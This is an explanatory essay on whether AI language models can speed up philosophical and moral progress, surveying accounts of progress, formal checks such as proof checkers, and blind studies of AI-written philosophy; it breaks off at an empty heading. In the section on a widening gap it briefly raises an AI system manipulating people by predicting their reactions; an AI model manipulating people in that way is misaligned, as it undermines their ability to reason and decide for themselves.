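# Can AI speed up philosophical and moral progress, and how would we tell?

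## What counts as progress in philosophy and in morals?

Philosophical progress is improvement in philosophy over time. Moral progress is improvement over time in moral beliefs, or in how people and institutions treat others. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of either has occurred, and more recently about what would count as progress. This disagreement now matters in practice because AI systems write philosophical essays and answer moral questions on request. A claim that they speed up philosophy or ethics is unclear unless it specifies what would happen faster.

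The AI systems discussed here are large language models, or "models" for short. A model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections with numerical weights. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, developers first train the network to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a training program then adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. After "To be or not to", for example, a trained model assigns most of the probability to "be". This stage, called pretraining, often uses trillions of words from websites, books and articles. It produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In a second stage, called posttraining, developers train the model on sample conversations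 and on answers that people have ranked, until it can answer questions and carry out tasks.

Millière and Buckner caution against inferring from how a model was trained that it only rearranges what people have already written. Models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and the task they were trained on does not fully describe what they can do.

### Questions with a check and questions without one

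Whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime is a verifiable question, because a computer program can check the answer in a moment. Proof checkers and experiments can check the answers to other verifiable questions. Now suppose a machine scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and assembles an exact copy on Mars. Does the traveller survive? Examining the copy will not help, since people who agree about every physical and psychological detail may still disagree about the answer. This is a conceptual question, meaning that arguments can bring progress on it, but there is no agreed method for settling it and no correct answer that anyone can look up or test for, though one may exist.

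Professional philosophers split roughly into thirds on whether the traveller survives. In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the first PhilPapers Survey, which 931 philosophers at 99 departments answered, according to Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers, 2014) reports that 36% accepted or leaned towards survival, 31% accepted or leaned towards death, and 33% gave some other answer. They were also divided on the main families of moral theory. Deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about more good, had 26%; consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, had 24%; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, had 18%. On 23 of the 30 questions, the most popular view had less than 60% support. The only view with more than 80% was that there is an external world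 and that scepticism about it is mistaken.

The follow-up survey covered 1,785 philosophers and 100 questions (Bourget and Chalmers, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*). *What Is Philosophical Progress?*, by Dellsén, Firing and colleagues, reports that an overwhelming majority of respondents took philosophy to aim at truth, knowledge or understanding. So most philosophers have not given up on answers, even though they disagree about them. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes how some have retreated, under pressure from the lack of consensus, to the position that philosophical questions have no true answers or that finding them is not the main goal.

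Chalmers thinks arguments fail to settle these questions, when proofs and experiments settle others, because opponents can easily deny a premise. Proofs start from axioms and experiments from observations, which are hard to reject. A philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always needs some further premise, and an opponent who dislikes the conclusion can reject that premise. The argument usually leads to a more refined version of the view it attacks. Chalmers grants that this explanation is fairly superficial, because it does not explain why philosophy lacks premises that everyone must accept.

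The line between the two kinds of question also moves. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics were once part of philosophy and became separate fields as their practitioners found better methods. Some questions moved with them, although psychology has not settled how mind relates to body. A question that looks conceptual today may become answerable once someone finds a method for it.

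### Progress as agreement on true answers

Chalmers proposes a demanding measure, collective convergence to the truth. One takes the questions that philosophers regarded as the big ones at the start of a period, measures how far they agreed then and how far they agree at the end, and counts the increase. The list has to come from the start of the period because a question tends to lose its place among the big ones once people agree on it, so that today's list will always show discord. For the degree of agreement he suggests a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha,

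α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed across all pairs of respondents and all questions, and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Full agreement gives 1. The benchmark is the rise in agreement over the same period in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

By that standard, Chalmers concludes, philosophy has done poorly. He acknowledges that his evidence is limited, because a survey from one year cannot show a trend and there was no survey of philosophers in 1809 to compare it with, so he compares two lists of problems instead. By his count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved another seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) had led to universal agreement. The comparison is rough, since Hilbert was choosing targets for research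 and Russell was introducing beginners to old puzzles, but the gap is wide enough that even a substantial correction would not close it.

Showing that philosophers disagree is nearly enough to show that they have not converged on the truth, but showing that they agree is not enough to show that they have, because a profession can converge on a mistake. An AI system that persuaded every philosopher of some theory of free will would produce a high value of alpha whether or not the theory was true. A system could also have the right answer without producing agreement. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* notes a persistent scepticism about basing philosophical beliefs on expert testimony. If philosophers treat an AI system's testimony as they treat a colleague's, a system with the right answer but no irresistible argument for it would persuade very few of them.

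Besides convergence on the large questions, Chalmers counts new distinctions, better arguments and a clearer view of the options as progress, along with agreement on smaller or negative points, such as that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. He complains that philosophers have made these kinds of progress without agreeing on the large questions, and that without agreement the community cannot be said to know the answers, even if some individual does.

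### Has philosophy solved anything?

Dietrich (2011) goes much further in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern campus. Aristotle faints from astonishment in the physics, cosmology and biology lectures, but he corrects the professor in the metaphysics class and recognises his own position, now called virtue ethics, in the ethics class. Dietrich thinks philosophers keep their subject up to date and mistake this for progress.

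Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, answers that philosophy's problems seem to stay the same because people confuse a topic with a question. Many philosophical problems, he argues, consist of three claims that cannot all be true. The first limits what can be true or reasonable to believe, the second says that some particular thing would fall outside that limit, and the third says that the thing exists. In Descartes's version of the mind–body problem, all truths depend on truths about extension in space, truths about thought do not depend on truths about extension, and there are truths about thought. Descartes accepted the first claim because he identified matter with extension. Later philosophers and scientists came to hold that matter fills space but is distinct from it, so they rejected that claim, and Descartes's argument that the mind cannot be material failed. Stoljar analyzes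 Hume's argument that it is never rational to infer the future from the past in the same way. That argument assumes that the premises of a rational inference must guarantee its conclusion, which is now widely rejected. On Stoljar's account, philosophers who still discuss mind and matter are working on a successor problem, as historians do when they settle one cause of a war and go on to ask about the next.

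How many philosophical problems count as solved depends on how finely one divides them. If every reformulation makes a new problem, solved problems are easy to find. Slezak (2018), in a reply also titled *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that some controversies about the mind have stayed essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century, and that Stoljar can overlook this because he avoids the historical evidence. Stoljar does, however, show that particular arguments by great philosophers have failed for reasons that almost everyone now accepts, which Dietrich has to deny. Whether that is *much* progress is a separate question. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Thinking about Progress*, suggest that the two camps can both be right, because learning that a thesis is false is progress, but usually less than learning what is true instead, since it rules out fewer possibilities.

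### Progress as understanding

Dellsén and colleagues give the most developed recent account of philosophical progress. They hold that philosophy advances on a subject when its research puts people in a position to understand that subject better, and that the advance is greater the more their understanding could improve. Progress in this sense doesn't require philosophers to agree or even to change their minds. On their definition, a person understands free will, for example, to the extent that they accurately and comprehensively represent what it depends on, what depends on it, and what has no bearing on it. Such understanding requires neither certainty nor justified belief.

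The phrase "in a position to" is motivated by a thought experiment from Alexander Bird. A scientist, Dr N., publishes a discovery in a minor journal. Everyone who read it dies or forgets it, and years later another researcher finds the paper and builds on it. It would be odd to say that the field went backwards in between, since the result was in the library all along. On this account, then, progress normally consists in good ideas becoming publicly available. Other achievements, such as asking a fruitful question, may only *promote* progress by making such ideas more likely later.

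Dellsén and colleagues' account explains well why philosophers value counterexamples. When Edmund Gettier described cases of justified true belief that are not knowledge, he did not say what knowledge is, but he put readers in a position to see that it requires more than justified true belief. The account's weakness is that it defines progress without explaining how to detect it on questions where nobody can check the facts. Understanding in this sense has to match the facts, and Dellsén and colleagues concede that it may be hard to tell whether a given episode has really put anyone in a better position to understand.

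One could avoid that difficulty by giving up the link with truth. Reflective equilibrium, a term from the political philosopher John Rawls, is the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Someone who thinks it wrong to make animals suffer for small benefits, but sees nothing wrong in eating factory-farmed chicken, has not reached it and must revise either the principle or the judgement. Helen Beebee bases her account of progress, "equilibrism", on a related idea. She holds that philosophers make progress by finding out which sets of views hold together under examination, and that asking which of those sets is true brings no further progress. Dellsén and colleagues reply that a theory of justice might cohere well with its author's other opinions and still be useless for making any society more just. That is a fair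 objection to treating coherence as the whole of progress, but coherence is clearly easier for an outsider to check than truth.

### Better beliefs and better conduct

Moral progress raises much the same choices and adds a new one, because morals can improve in what people think or in what they do. Nearly everyone agrees that if anything counts as moral progress, the abolition of slavery does. Thomas Jefferson wrote against slavery but went on owning slaves, so his beliefs were ahead of his conduct. A planter who freed his slaves only because the law forced him to, and who thought the law unjust, improved his conduct but not his beliefs. Belief and conduct can also differ across the whole world. Dietrich points out that slavery is now illegal in every country and maintains that there are nevertheless more slaves than ever. Someone who counts condemnations of slavery and someone who counts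 enslaved people could therefore disagree about whether there has been any progress.

Dietrich also denies philosophers the credit. He argues that political leaders and activists changed attitudes and laws, and that philosophers followed, with a few exceptions such as Locke on equal rights and Mill on the rights of women. Philosophers still don't agree on *why* slavery is wrong. Dietrich means this as a criticism of philosophy, but it also shows that moral progress does not have to wait for philosophical progress, since people can recognise that slavery is wrong, and act on it, while the theory is still disputed. An AI system might therefore improve moral theory without doing much for morals, or change behaviour without producing any new ideas.

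What "better" means here depends on whether moral realism is true. A moral realist holds that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, and an anti-realist denies this. In the 2009 survey, 56% of philosophers leaned towards realism and 28% towards anti-realism. For a realist, slavery was wrong even when almost nobody objected to it, and abolitionists came closer to a fact that their opponents had missed. An anti-realist can't appeal to such a fact, but can state the standard openly and say that, for anyone who cares about human welfare and freedom, a world without slavery is better than a world with it. An anti-realist can also appeal to reflective equilibrium. Defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and many of them professed principles of liberty that their practice contradicted. Correcting those beliefs and pointing out the contradiction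 would undermine most of their position by their own standards.

A slaveholder with accurate facts and consistent principles is a hard case for anti-realists, because they can only oppose him, while realists can call him mistaken. But this advantage helps realists little in measuring progress, since they have no instrument for detecting moral facts and must judge past societies by the moral beliefs they now hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more basic reason to keep the concept of progress: without some version of it, it is hard even to describe gains in human rights, or the spread of illiberal populism, as anything other than change.

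*Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, an essay posted to an online forum, expects new discoveries, together with consistent reasoning, to settle almost all moral disputes. It also lists claims that no fact seems to support or refute, such as the claim that everyone's experiences matter equally. Someone who rejects that claim has not made an error that an experiment could expose, and the essay acknowledges having no theory of what makes an argument for such a claim good. Whether its optimism is justified therefore depends on how many disputes rest on claims like this, and nobody has counted them.

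### A test case from personal identity

The accounts disagree most clearly about whether a small, ordinary contribution counts as progress. The most popular theory of personal identity in the 2009 survey, with 34%, was the psychological view, which holds, roughly, that a later person is the same as an earlier one if the right chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects them. If the machine on Mars malfunctions and builds two copies of the traveller, each copy has the right connection to the traveller. If that connection is enough for identity, both copies are the traveller, and so they are the same person as each other, which they plainly are not. Philosophers have known this objection for decades. Suppose they had not, and a model produced it tomorrow.

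By Chalmers's strict measure, the objection is not yet progress. A defender of the psychological view can add that the connection preserves identity only when there is a single successor, and keep the rest of the view. There would be progress if, years later, more philosophers held the true view than before. In his looser sense, the objection counts as progress at once, since it rules out one simple version of a theory. Dietrich would presumably see it as another step in a debate that Aristotle could join. For Stoljar, the objection sets up a problem consisting of three claims that conflict: facts about identity depend only on psychological connections; those connections cannot determine which copy is the traveller; and there is a fact about which copy is the traveller. Progress comes when philosophers resolve the conflict by giving up or amending one of the claims.

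If the objection is sound, Dellsén and colleagues could count it as progress from the day it became public, because readers could then see that identity depends on something besides psychological connection. It would not count if it stayed in one user's private chat log, however good it was. Under equilibrism, both the objection and the repair count as progress, because each shows which views hold together. The objection is hardest to count as progress if progress means growth in *knowledge*. Dellsén and colleagues explain that, on a common view of justification, people are not entitled to be confident when others who are equally competent disagree with them. On that view, nobody would know what the objection shows as long as able philosophers disputed it.

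The objection might also matter to ethics. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* argues that if personal identity has no deep reality, then moral theories that distinguish sharply between helping existing people and creating new ones must be false. If the argument holds, that would be progress in moral belief, but it would be progress in conduct only once it changed how someone treated others.

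### What to measure

Someone who accepts Chalmers's measure would fix a list of big questions now, survey philosophers at intervals, and check whether agreement rises faster once AI-written arguments circulate. They would also need to study why people changed their minds, because agreement rises whether good reasons or fluent prose persuaded them. To apply Stoljar's account, one would take an individual problem, write down its conflicting claims, and ask whether specialists have abandoned one of them and whether an AI system supplied the reason. To test Dietrich's denial of progress, one would look for a single big question that philosophers have stopped debating because they have the answer.

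Dellsén and colleagues provisionally define understanding as the ability to explain and predict correctly. If progress means greater understanding, experimenters could test for it by giving readers an AI-written argument and then asking them which changes to a case would alter the verdict, and why. The number of readers the argument persuaded would not matter. On conceptual questions, the experimenters would still have no established answers to check against, so they would have to rely on experts to judge the argument and on a literature search to see whether anyone had made it before. Equilibrism requires only a count of the contradictions that an AI system finds and the consistent positions that it maps, and a careful reader can verify most of these line by line.

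Measures of moral progress cover both beliefs and conduct. Surveys can track what people condemn, and interviews can test whether their principles fit their judgements. Evidence about conduct includes laws and, for slavery, the number of people still held. A realist and an anti-realist could use the same figures, but they would disagree about whether improvement means that people are getting closer to the truth or to a standard the two of them happen to share.

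## Why might AI speed up philosophy, and what could hold it back?

People who predict that AI will speed up philosophy may mean that philosophers will publish more, that they will settle formal questions sooner (such as whether four moral principles can all be true together), or that they will settle conceptual questions sooner (such as whether a traveller survives teletransportation to Mars). Publishing more is the easiest of these to achieve, because a model can draft an essay in minutes. But philosophers could publish ten times as much without resolving any of their current disagreements, so a case for faster philosophy has to explain how AI would help settle questions.

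### Philosophy without a laboratory

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate is a personal judgement with no date attached. The essay also makes the weaker claim that AI systems that missed the right answers would probably still come closer to them than humans do.

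One reason the essay gives is that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people do it by reasoning rather than observation. A philosophical argument is ready for criticism as soon as someone writes it down, whereas a new drug has to go through years of trials, however quickly an AI system designs it. Another reason is that advanced AI would supply a vast amount of cheap intellectual labour, some of which could go into inventing better philosophical methods.

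Experiments slow science down, but they also catch mistakes. Humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, according to a critic commenting on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a 2023 post by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy. If each step of an argument independently has a 99% chance of being sound, a chain of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being sound throughout, and no experiment will show which step failed. Extra reviewers help if they can recognise the bad step when they see it. Copies of a single model may all miss it, so agreement among a thousand copies is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who reached the same view independently.

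The critic's remedy, learning philosophy by building companies and institutions, is less convincing. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. The critic's main example is why people do things, which is largely a question for psychology.

### What evolution produced by accident

Bentham's Bulldog also argues from what humans already know. People know that the universe is billions of years old and did not begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age, although no observation could distinguish the two. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers also know that average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, is not the right moral view. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and their ability to work such things out was a by-product. Engineers who aim for philosophical ability should therefore be able to produce at least as much of it.

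This argument is only as strong as the claim that humans have philosophical knowledge, and the more interesting examples of such knowledge are weaker. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and erase her memory after each waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that the answer is one third. A commenter on the essay *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) cites the same answer as an example of a mistake people stubbornly get stuck in. At most one of them knows the answer, and anyone building AI philosophers would need a way to tell which.

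Another reply is that humans have moral insight only because moral facts are facts about humans, such as what they would value after ideal reflection. An AI system might then lack this insight. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this could not explain knowledge about other subjects, such as the nature of time, and that an AI system could study human attitudes as it studies anything else. This answer is right but incomplete, because nobody has observed what people would value after ideal reflection.

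The evolutionary argument makes it hard to believe that only human brains can do philosophy, but it gives much less reason to expect faster progress. Human-level AI philosophers in unlimited numbers might just have more of the debates that humans already have. Bentham's Bulldog accepts a version of this point, granting that models that merely improved until they exceeded the best philosophers would probably still fail to agree on the hardest questions.

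### The comparison with writing

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros say they think AI tools could help philosophy in a way comparable to writing, even without artificial philosophers. They ask readers to imagine waking up to find that every book, article and notebook has vanished. Philosophy would be much worse off, because writing frees philosophers from relying on memory and lets them argue with people in other places and centuries.

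Clay and Ontiveros describe tools that would recommend reading, summarise a literature, map how positions bear on one another, simulate an opponent, translate prose into formal logic, and work out what follows from a set of claims. A philosopher could ask what Philippa Foot would say about a draft, or enter thousands of propositions about the mind and get back the sets of them that are consistent. They argue that philosophers with these tools would be better at finding alternatives to their views, detecting errors, framing questions and constructing arguments. This would make them more likely to arrive at true views, or at least to get closer to them, and on their account philosophy progresses when that happens.

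The second step is the doubtful one. A tool that finds a flaw in an argument will also help its author fix it, and Chalmers observed that philosophical arguments usually end in a more refined version of the view under attack. Clay and Ontiveros reply that words such as "error" and "justify" already refer to truth, since an error in reasoning is, for the most part, something that leads to falsehood. This is true of errors that a tool correctly identifies, but on conceptual questions the two sides often disagree about which step is the error.

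The history of writing supports both sides of this dispute. Philosophers have had writing for well over two thousand years, and it gave them a literature to build on, but they still disagree about the big questions. If AI has a similar effect, it will probably give philosophers more to build on without bringing them much closer to agreement.

In a pilot study for *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Noichl had language models read 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI and extract the 6,059 positions they discussed, scoring each from −1 to 1 for whether the author opposed or supported it. He then mapped the articles so that those on the same topic sit apart if they take opposite sides. Supporters and opponents of the Chinese room argument, John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, formed separate clusters. Noichl offers this use of AI as a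 lower bound on what it can do for philosophy, valuable even if models can't write interesting philosophy themselves. He doubted that they would soon reason well enough to do so, partly because they seemed weak at abstract reasoning, but their progress in mathematics has since made that reason outdated.

### What a proof checker contributes

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer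 to check. The communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

A proof checker is a fairly small program that goes through a proof line by line and accepts each line only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions and earlier lines. Who or what wrote the proof, and how, makes no difference. Nobody has to read 17 million lines, but people still have to read the axioms, the definitions and the final statement to make sure that the theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis and that no one has assumed it under another name.

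Abundant AI labour is useful in mathematics because proofs can be checked automatically. A model can try a million bad proofs, and a proof checker will easily reject them all and keep the one that works. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for each proof that passes. Once a proof passes, sceptical mathematicians can dispute only the statement and the axioms.

Philosophical essays need human readers, who are slow and often disagree. If AI doubles the number of essays but the number of careful readers stays the same, each essay will get half as much attention on average. A good new argument could then take longer to have any effect, because readers would have to find it among more essays.

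### Where philosophy has a similar check

Some of philosophy is already close to mathematics. A reader replying to a sceptical piece about AI by the philosopher Daniel Kaufman pointed out that logic, and parts of metaphysics and the philosophy of science, are about proving things. A proof checker can do most of the same work in these fields as it does in number theory.

The simplest case is checking whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. Clay and Ontiveros give the example of a program that takes two premises. The first is that a physical duplicate of a person with no consciousness is possible. The second is that if such a duplicate is possible, a theory called eliminative materialism is false. The program concludes that the theory is false. It can guarantee that this conclusion follows from the premises, but it can't establish whether such a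 duplicate is possible, which is what philosophers disagree about.

Formal decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, has a similar division. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box. It has also put $1 million in an opaque box, but only if it predicted that the player would take the opaque box and leave the clear one. The player may take the opaque box or both. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, the average winnings in dollars are

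opaque box only: *p* × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

so players who take only the opaque box do better on average whenever *p* is above 0.5005. A program can confirm this. It can equally confirm that, whatever the predictor has already done, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Defenders of taking both boxes generally accept the first calculation, and their opponents accept the second. They disagree about which of the two should guide a rational person, and no further calculation decides that.

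The most impressive results of this kind come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose a billion people have excellent lives, with a welfare of 100 each. Raising them all to 101 and adding another billion people at 10 seems an improvement, since the original people are better off and the new people have lives worth living. Then giving all two billion a welfare of 60 seems a further improvement, because welfare is more equal and the total rises from 111 billion to 120 billion. Repeating these two steps enough times leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Each step seemed an improvement, yet most people find it hard to believe that the final outcome is better than the first.

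At least one of four claims must therefore be false:

- It is an improvement to make everyone better off and add people whose lives are worth living.
- Of two populations of the same size, one with more total welfare and perfect equality is better.
- If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
- An enormous population with lives barely worth living is not better than a billion people with excellent lives.

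Once someone has written the four claims in a formal language, a checker can verify that they conflict. AI systems could find many more such conflicts, and faster than philosophers do now. Stoljar treats philosophical problems as sets of incompatible claims, so on his account this would be progress, or at least the start of it. But the theorem doesn't show which claim to give up. Some philosophers accept the enormous population, and others reject one of the other three claims.

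So the optimists have the best evidence for their claim that AI can help settle formal questions faster. How much it would also speed up work on conceptual questions depends on how many of those disputes persist because someone's position hides a contradiction, rather than because people start from different premises.

### Debates with no last round

Dai starts from the same contrast to explain why philosophy is hard to automate. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he compares mathematics to the problems that computer scientists call NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to check. Once others have checked a proof, the debate is over. In philosophy, a good argument needs a good reply to every objection, and each reply must itself survive every further objection. There may be no fixed limit on the number of rounds this takes.

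Dai also compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that may revise its answer any number of times before it settles on the right one. Anyone watching knows it will get there eventually, but can never tell whether the current answer is final. If philosophy is like this, a faster machine would reach the truth sooner, but no one could tell when it had.

Dai thinks people understand metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it works, too poorly to copy philosophical reasoning with confidence. He divides that reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and revising how one does both in response to earlier reasoning. He expected machine learning to manage evaluation at best, because there were too few good examples of proposing ideas to learn from, and because the revisions happen inside people's heads, where training data can't record them. Models now propose arguments readily,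 so his doubt about proposing looks weaker than it did in 2019. But it is still hard to see in finished texts how a thinker's standards slowly changed.

The best answer to Dai comes from Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes his view that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than theirs differ from one another. On this view, philosophy advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers rather than relying on visionaries. If so, AI systems that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The essay still concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

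A commenter there asks why, if philosophy is an ordinary science, nobody has a formal account of it. Mathematics has axiomatic set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those a shorter program can describe. Both are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing like them. Williamson could reasonably reply that sciences made progress long before anyone formalised them. Even so, his conclusion about AI requires more than similar methods. AI systems advanced so quickly in mathematics because they could learn which of their attempts had failed, and philosophy could use all the same methods and still lack that feedback.

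Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), compares philosophy with other subjects that are hard to check. Nobody can test a ten-year forecast today, but forecasters can practise on shorter forecasts and see how they did. Philosophers, especially in ethics, never get results like these to check their answers against.

### Good reasoning from bad starting points

Even flawless reasoning may not lead to the truth. One AI system might start from the principle that everyone's suffering matters equally, and another from the principle that only one nation's suffering matters. If each removed every contradiction from its views and worked out all their consequences, they would still disagree. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reflection might only make a system's beliefs more consistent, which would leave it in error if its starting points were wrong.

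Probability theory gives the objection an exact form. When someone learns a new fact,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the fact if the claim is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false).

Two people with very different opinions about a medicine will come to agree as trial results accumulate, because the results are more likely under one hypothesis than the other. But if a fact is equally likely whether or not a moral claim is true, learning it shouldn't make even a very fast and intelligent AI more or less confident in the claim.

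Bentham's Bulldog hopes that better systems would also start from better intuitions. Psychologists understand why many human intuitions go wrong. For example, people fail to care in proportion to the size of a disaster because they can't picture large numbers. An AI system might not share this weakness. The intuitions that make it accurate about physics might also be reliable about ethics, and some proposals for training AI philosophers rely on this. Removing the known biases would be a real gain, but moral philosophers disagree about whether many other intuitions are biases, such as the feeling that one owes more to one's own children than to strangers.

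There may also be no uniquely correct way to extend existing moral practice to new cases. Carlsmith's example is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Different ways of extending the practice may give different verdicts, with no fact making one of them right, and people may still care a great deal that AI systems extend it the way they themselves would. Training a system to do ethics would then be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing it up in a culture. Carlsmith expects advanced systems to become able to do philosophy in a human way without special effort, and is more worried about whether they will be disposed to do it.

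### Does philosophy require feeling?

Kaufman (2026), in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, objects that beauty, value, obligation and virtue all involve human feelings and perceptions. He asks how software could help philosophers understand things it cannot feel, see, hear or care about. A system that has never been in pain might repeat that pain is bad without understanding why.

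Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn human intuitions from human writing, and that current models already agree that pointless, intense pain is bad. Learning from writing should work well for experiences that people have often described. It is less reassuring for new cases, such as the inner life of an unfamiliar kind of mind, where people have not yet formed judgments for models to learn. The essay also replies that if philosophy needs consciousness, people should build conscious AI systems to do it. They would then need to know which systems are conscious, which is itself an unsolved conceptual question. They would also have to consider whether it is right to create beings that can suffer so that they can work on ethics.

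The objection has little force against the tools that Clay and Ontiveros describe, which would be useful even if they understood nothing. People can supply the judgement that pain is bad, and a program can work out what follows from it. The objection also doesn't affect formal questions, since checking the population theorem doesn't require having felt pain.

Kaufman objects more radically that philosophy was never meant to accumulate truths. He thinks a philosophical work, like a literary one, expresses a particular person's outlook and voice, so it matters where the ideas came from. On this view, speeding up philosophy makes no more sense than speeding up poetry. In a reply to Kaufman, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggests a position in between. On this account, philosophers know which arguments fail and why, even if they don't know which theory of mind is true. For instance, they know that behaviourism,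 which identifies pain with a tendency to behave in certain ways, has trouble with imaginary people who feel pain but never show it. Much of this work consists of trying objections and variations one after another, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at it. Another reader adds that philosophers may gain something from working a problem out themselves, which could outweigh the time a model would save them.

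### A widening gap

Philosophy could speed up and still fall behind science. If AI made science ten times faster and philosophy twice as fast, five years would bring fifty years of science and ten years of philosophy. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argues that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. A society might, for example, become able to make its values permanent before it had good reasons for them.

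In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai expects philosophy to lag because good examples of it are scarce in AI training data. Image generators of the time had the same problem with hands, and could paint convincing landscapes but gave people six fingers. Dai expected developers to fix this, since anyone can recognise a badly drawn hand and take more photographs of real ones. He argues that good philosophy is harder to recognise and to produce. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as he predicted, but his prediction about philosophy remains untested.

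One commenter replied to Dai that people would notice if AI systems were bad at philosophy and would not rely on them, just as nobody would use an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The comparison is weak because a bad philosopher may still be persuasive, while a proof checker would expose a bad mathematician at once. Dai also worries that new technologies will force people to make decisions whether or not they trust their advisers.

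Carlsmith is less worried about most of this. People often get philosophical questions wrong and usually recover, and he thinks they need to take the next few steps well without having solved everything in advance. He makes an exception for manipulation. Nobody has a precise account of where honest persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and an AI system that can predict people's reactions will face that question constantly. It may not be able to settle the question by asking people, because if it can predict that one wording will get a yes and another a no, it has to decide what counts as manipulation before it can ask.

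## Do philosophers rate AI answers as highly as human ones when the source is hidden?

Software can't grade an essay on free will the way it can check a proof, so the obvious substitute is to have a panel of philosophers grade it. But their opinion of AI may affect their grades, because a reader who expects empty prose from a model will tend to find it. In a blind rating, the raters don't know who or what wrote the text, so they have to judge the text itself.

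### Picking out Dennett

An early experiment tested whether readers could tell a philosopher's answers from a language model's. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without selecting the best ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

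The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, one about robots and one about free will, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, at 48%. Another 98 people with no special background tried to pick the human philosopher's answer. They averaged 1.20 correct out of five, when guessing would give 1.00.

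If the experts recognised Dennett's answer in a fraction *k* of cases and guessed among the five answers in the rest, then *k* + 0.2(1 − *k*) = 0.51, so they recognised it about 39% of the time. The model's four answers shared the other 49% of the experts' choices, about 12% each, so they still did much worse than Dennett's.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat the difficulty of telling the model's answers from Dennett's as an indirect measure of quality, but it is a loose one. A model could pass for Dennett by copying his favourite examples and phrases while arguing badly. It could also argue better than he did, but in a way that any expert would recognise as someone else's. Resembling Dennett is evidence of quality mainly because he wrote well, so a muddled answer would stand out.

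The participants read finished answers and could not ask follow-up questions, so the experiment was also not a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine. A follow-up question might have exposed an answer that sounded right but had no worked-out position behind it.

Few experiments like this exist in philosophy. *From Text to Discovery* (Afroogh, Pouresmaeil and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 151 papers on how researchers use models, and its short discussion of philosophy still relied on the GPT-3 result. Newer models are still detectable. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants identified the source of justifications for moral and other choices more often than chance, though less than 75% of the time.

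### Three years of blind scores

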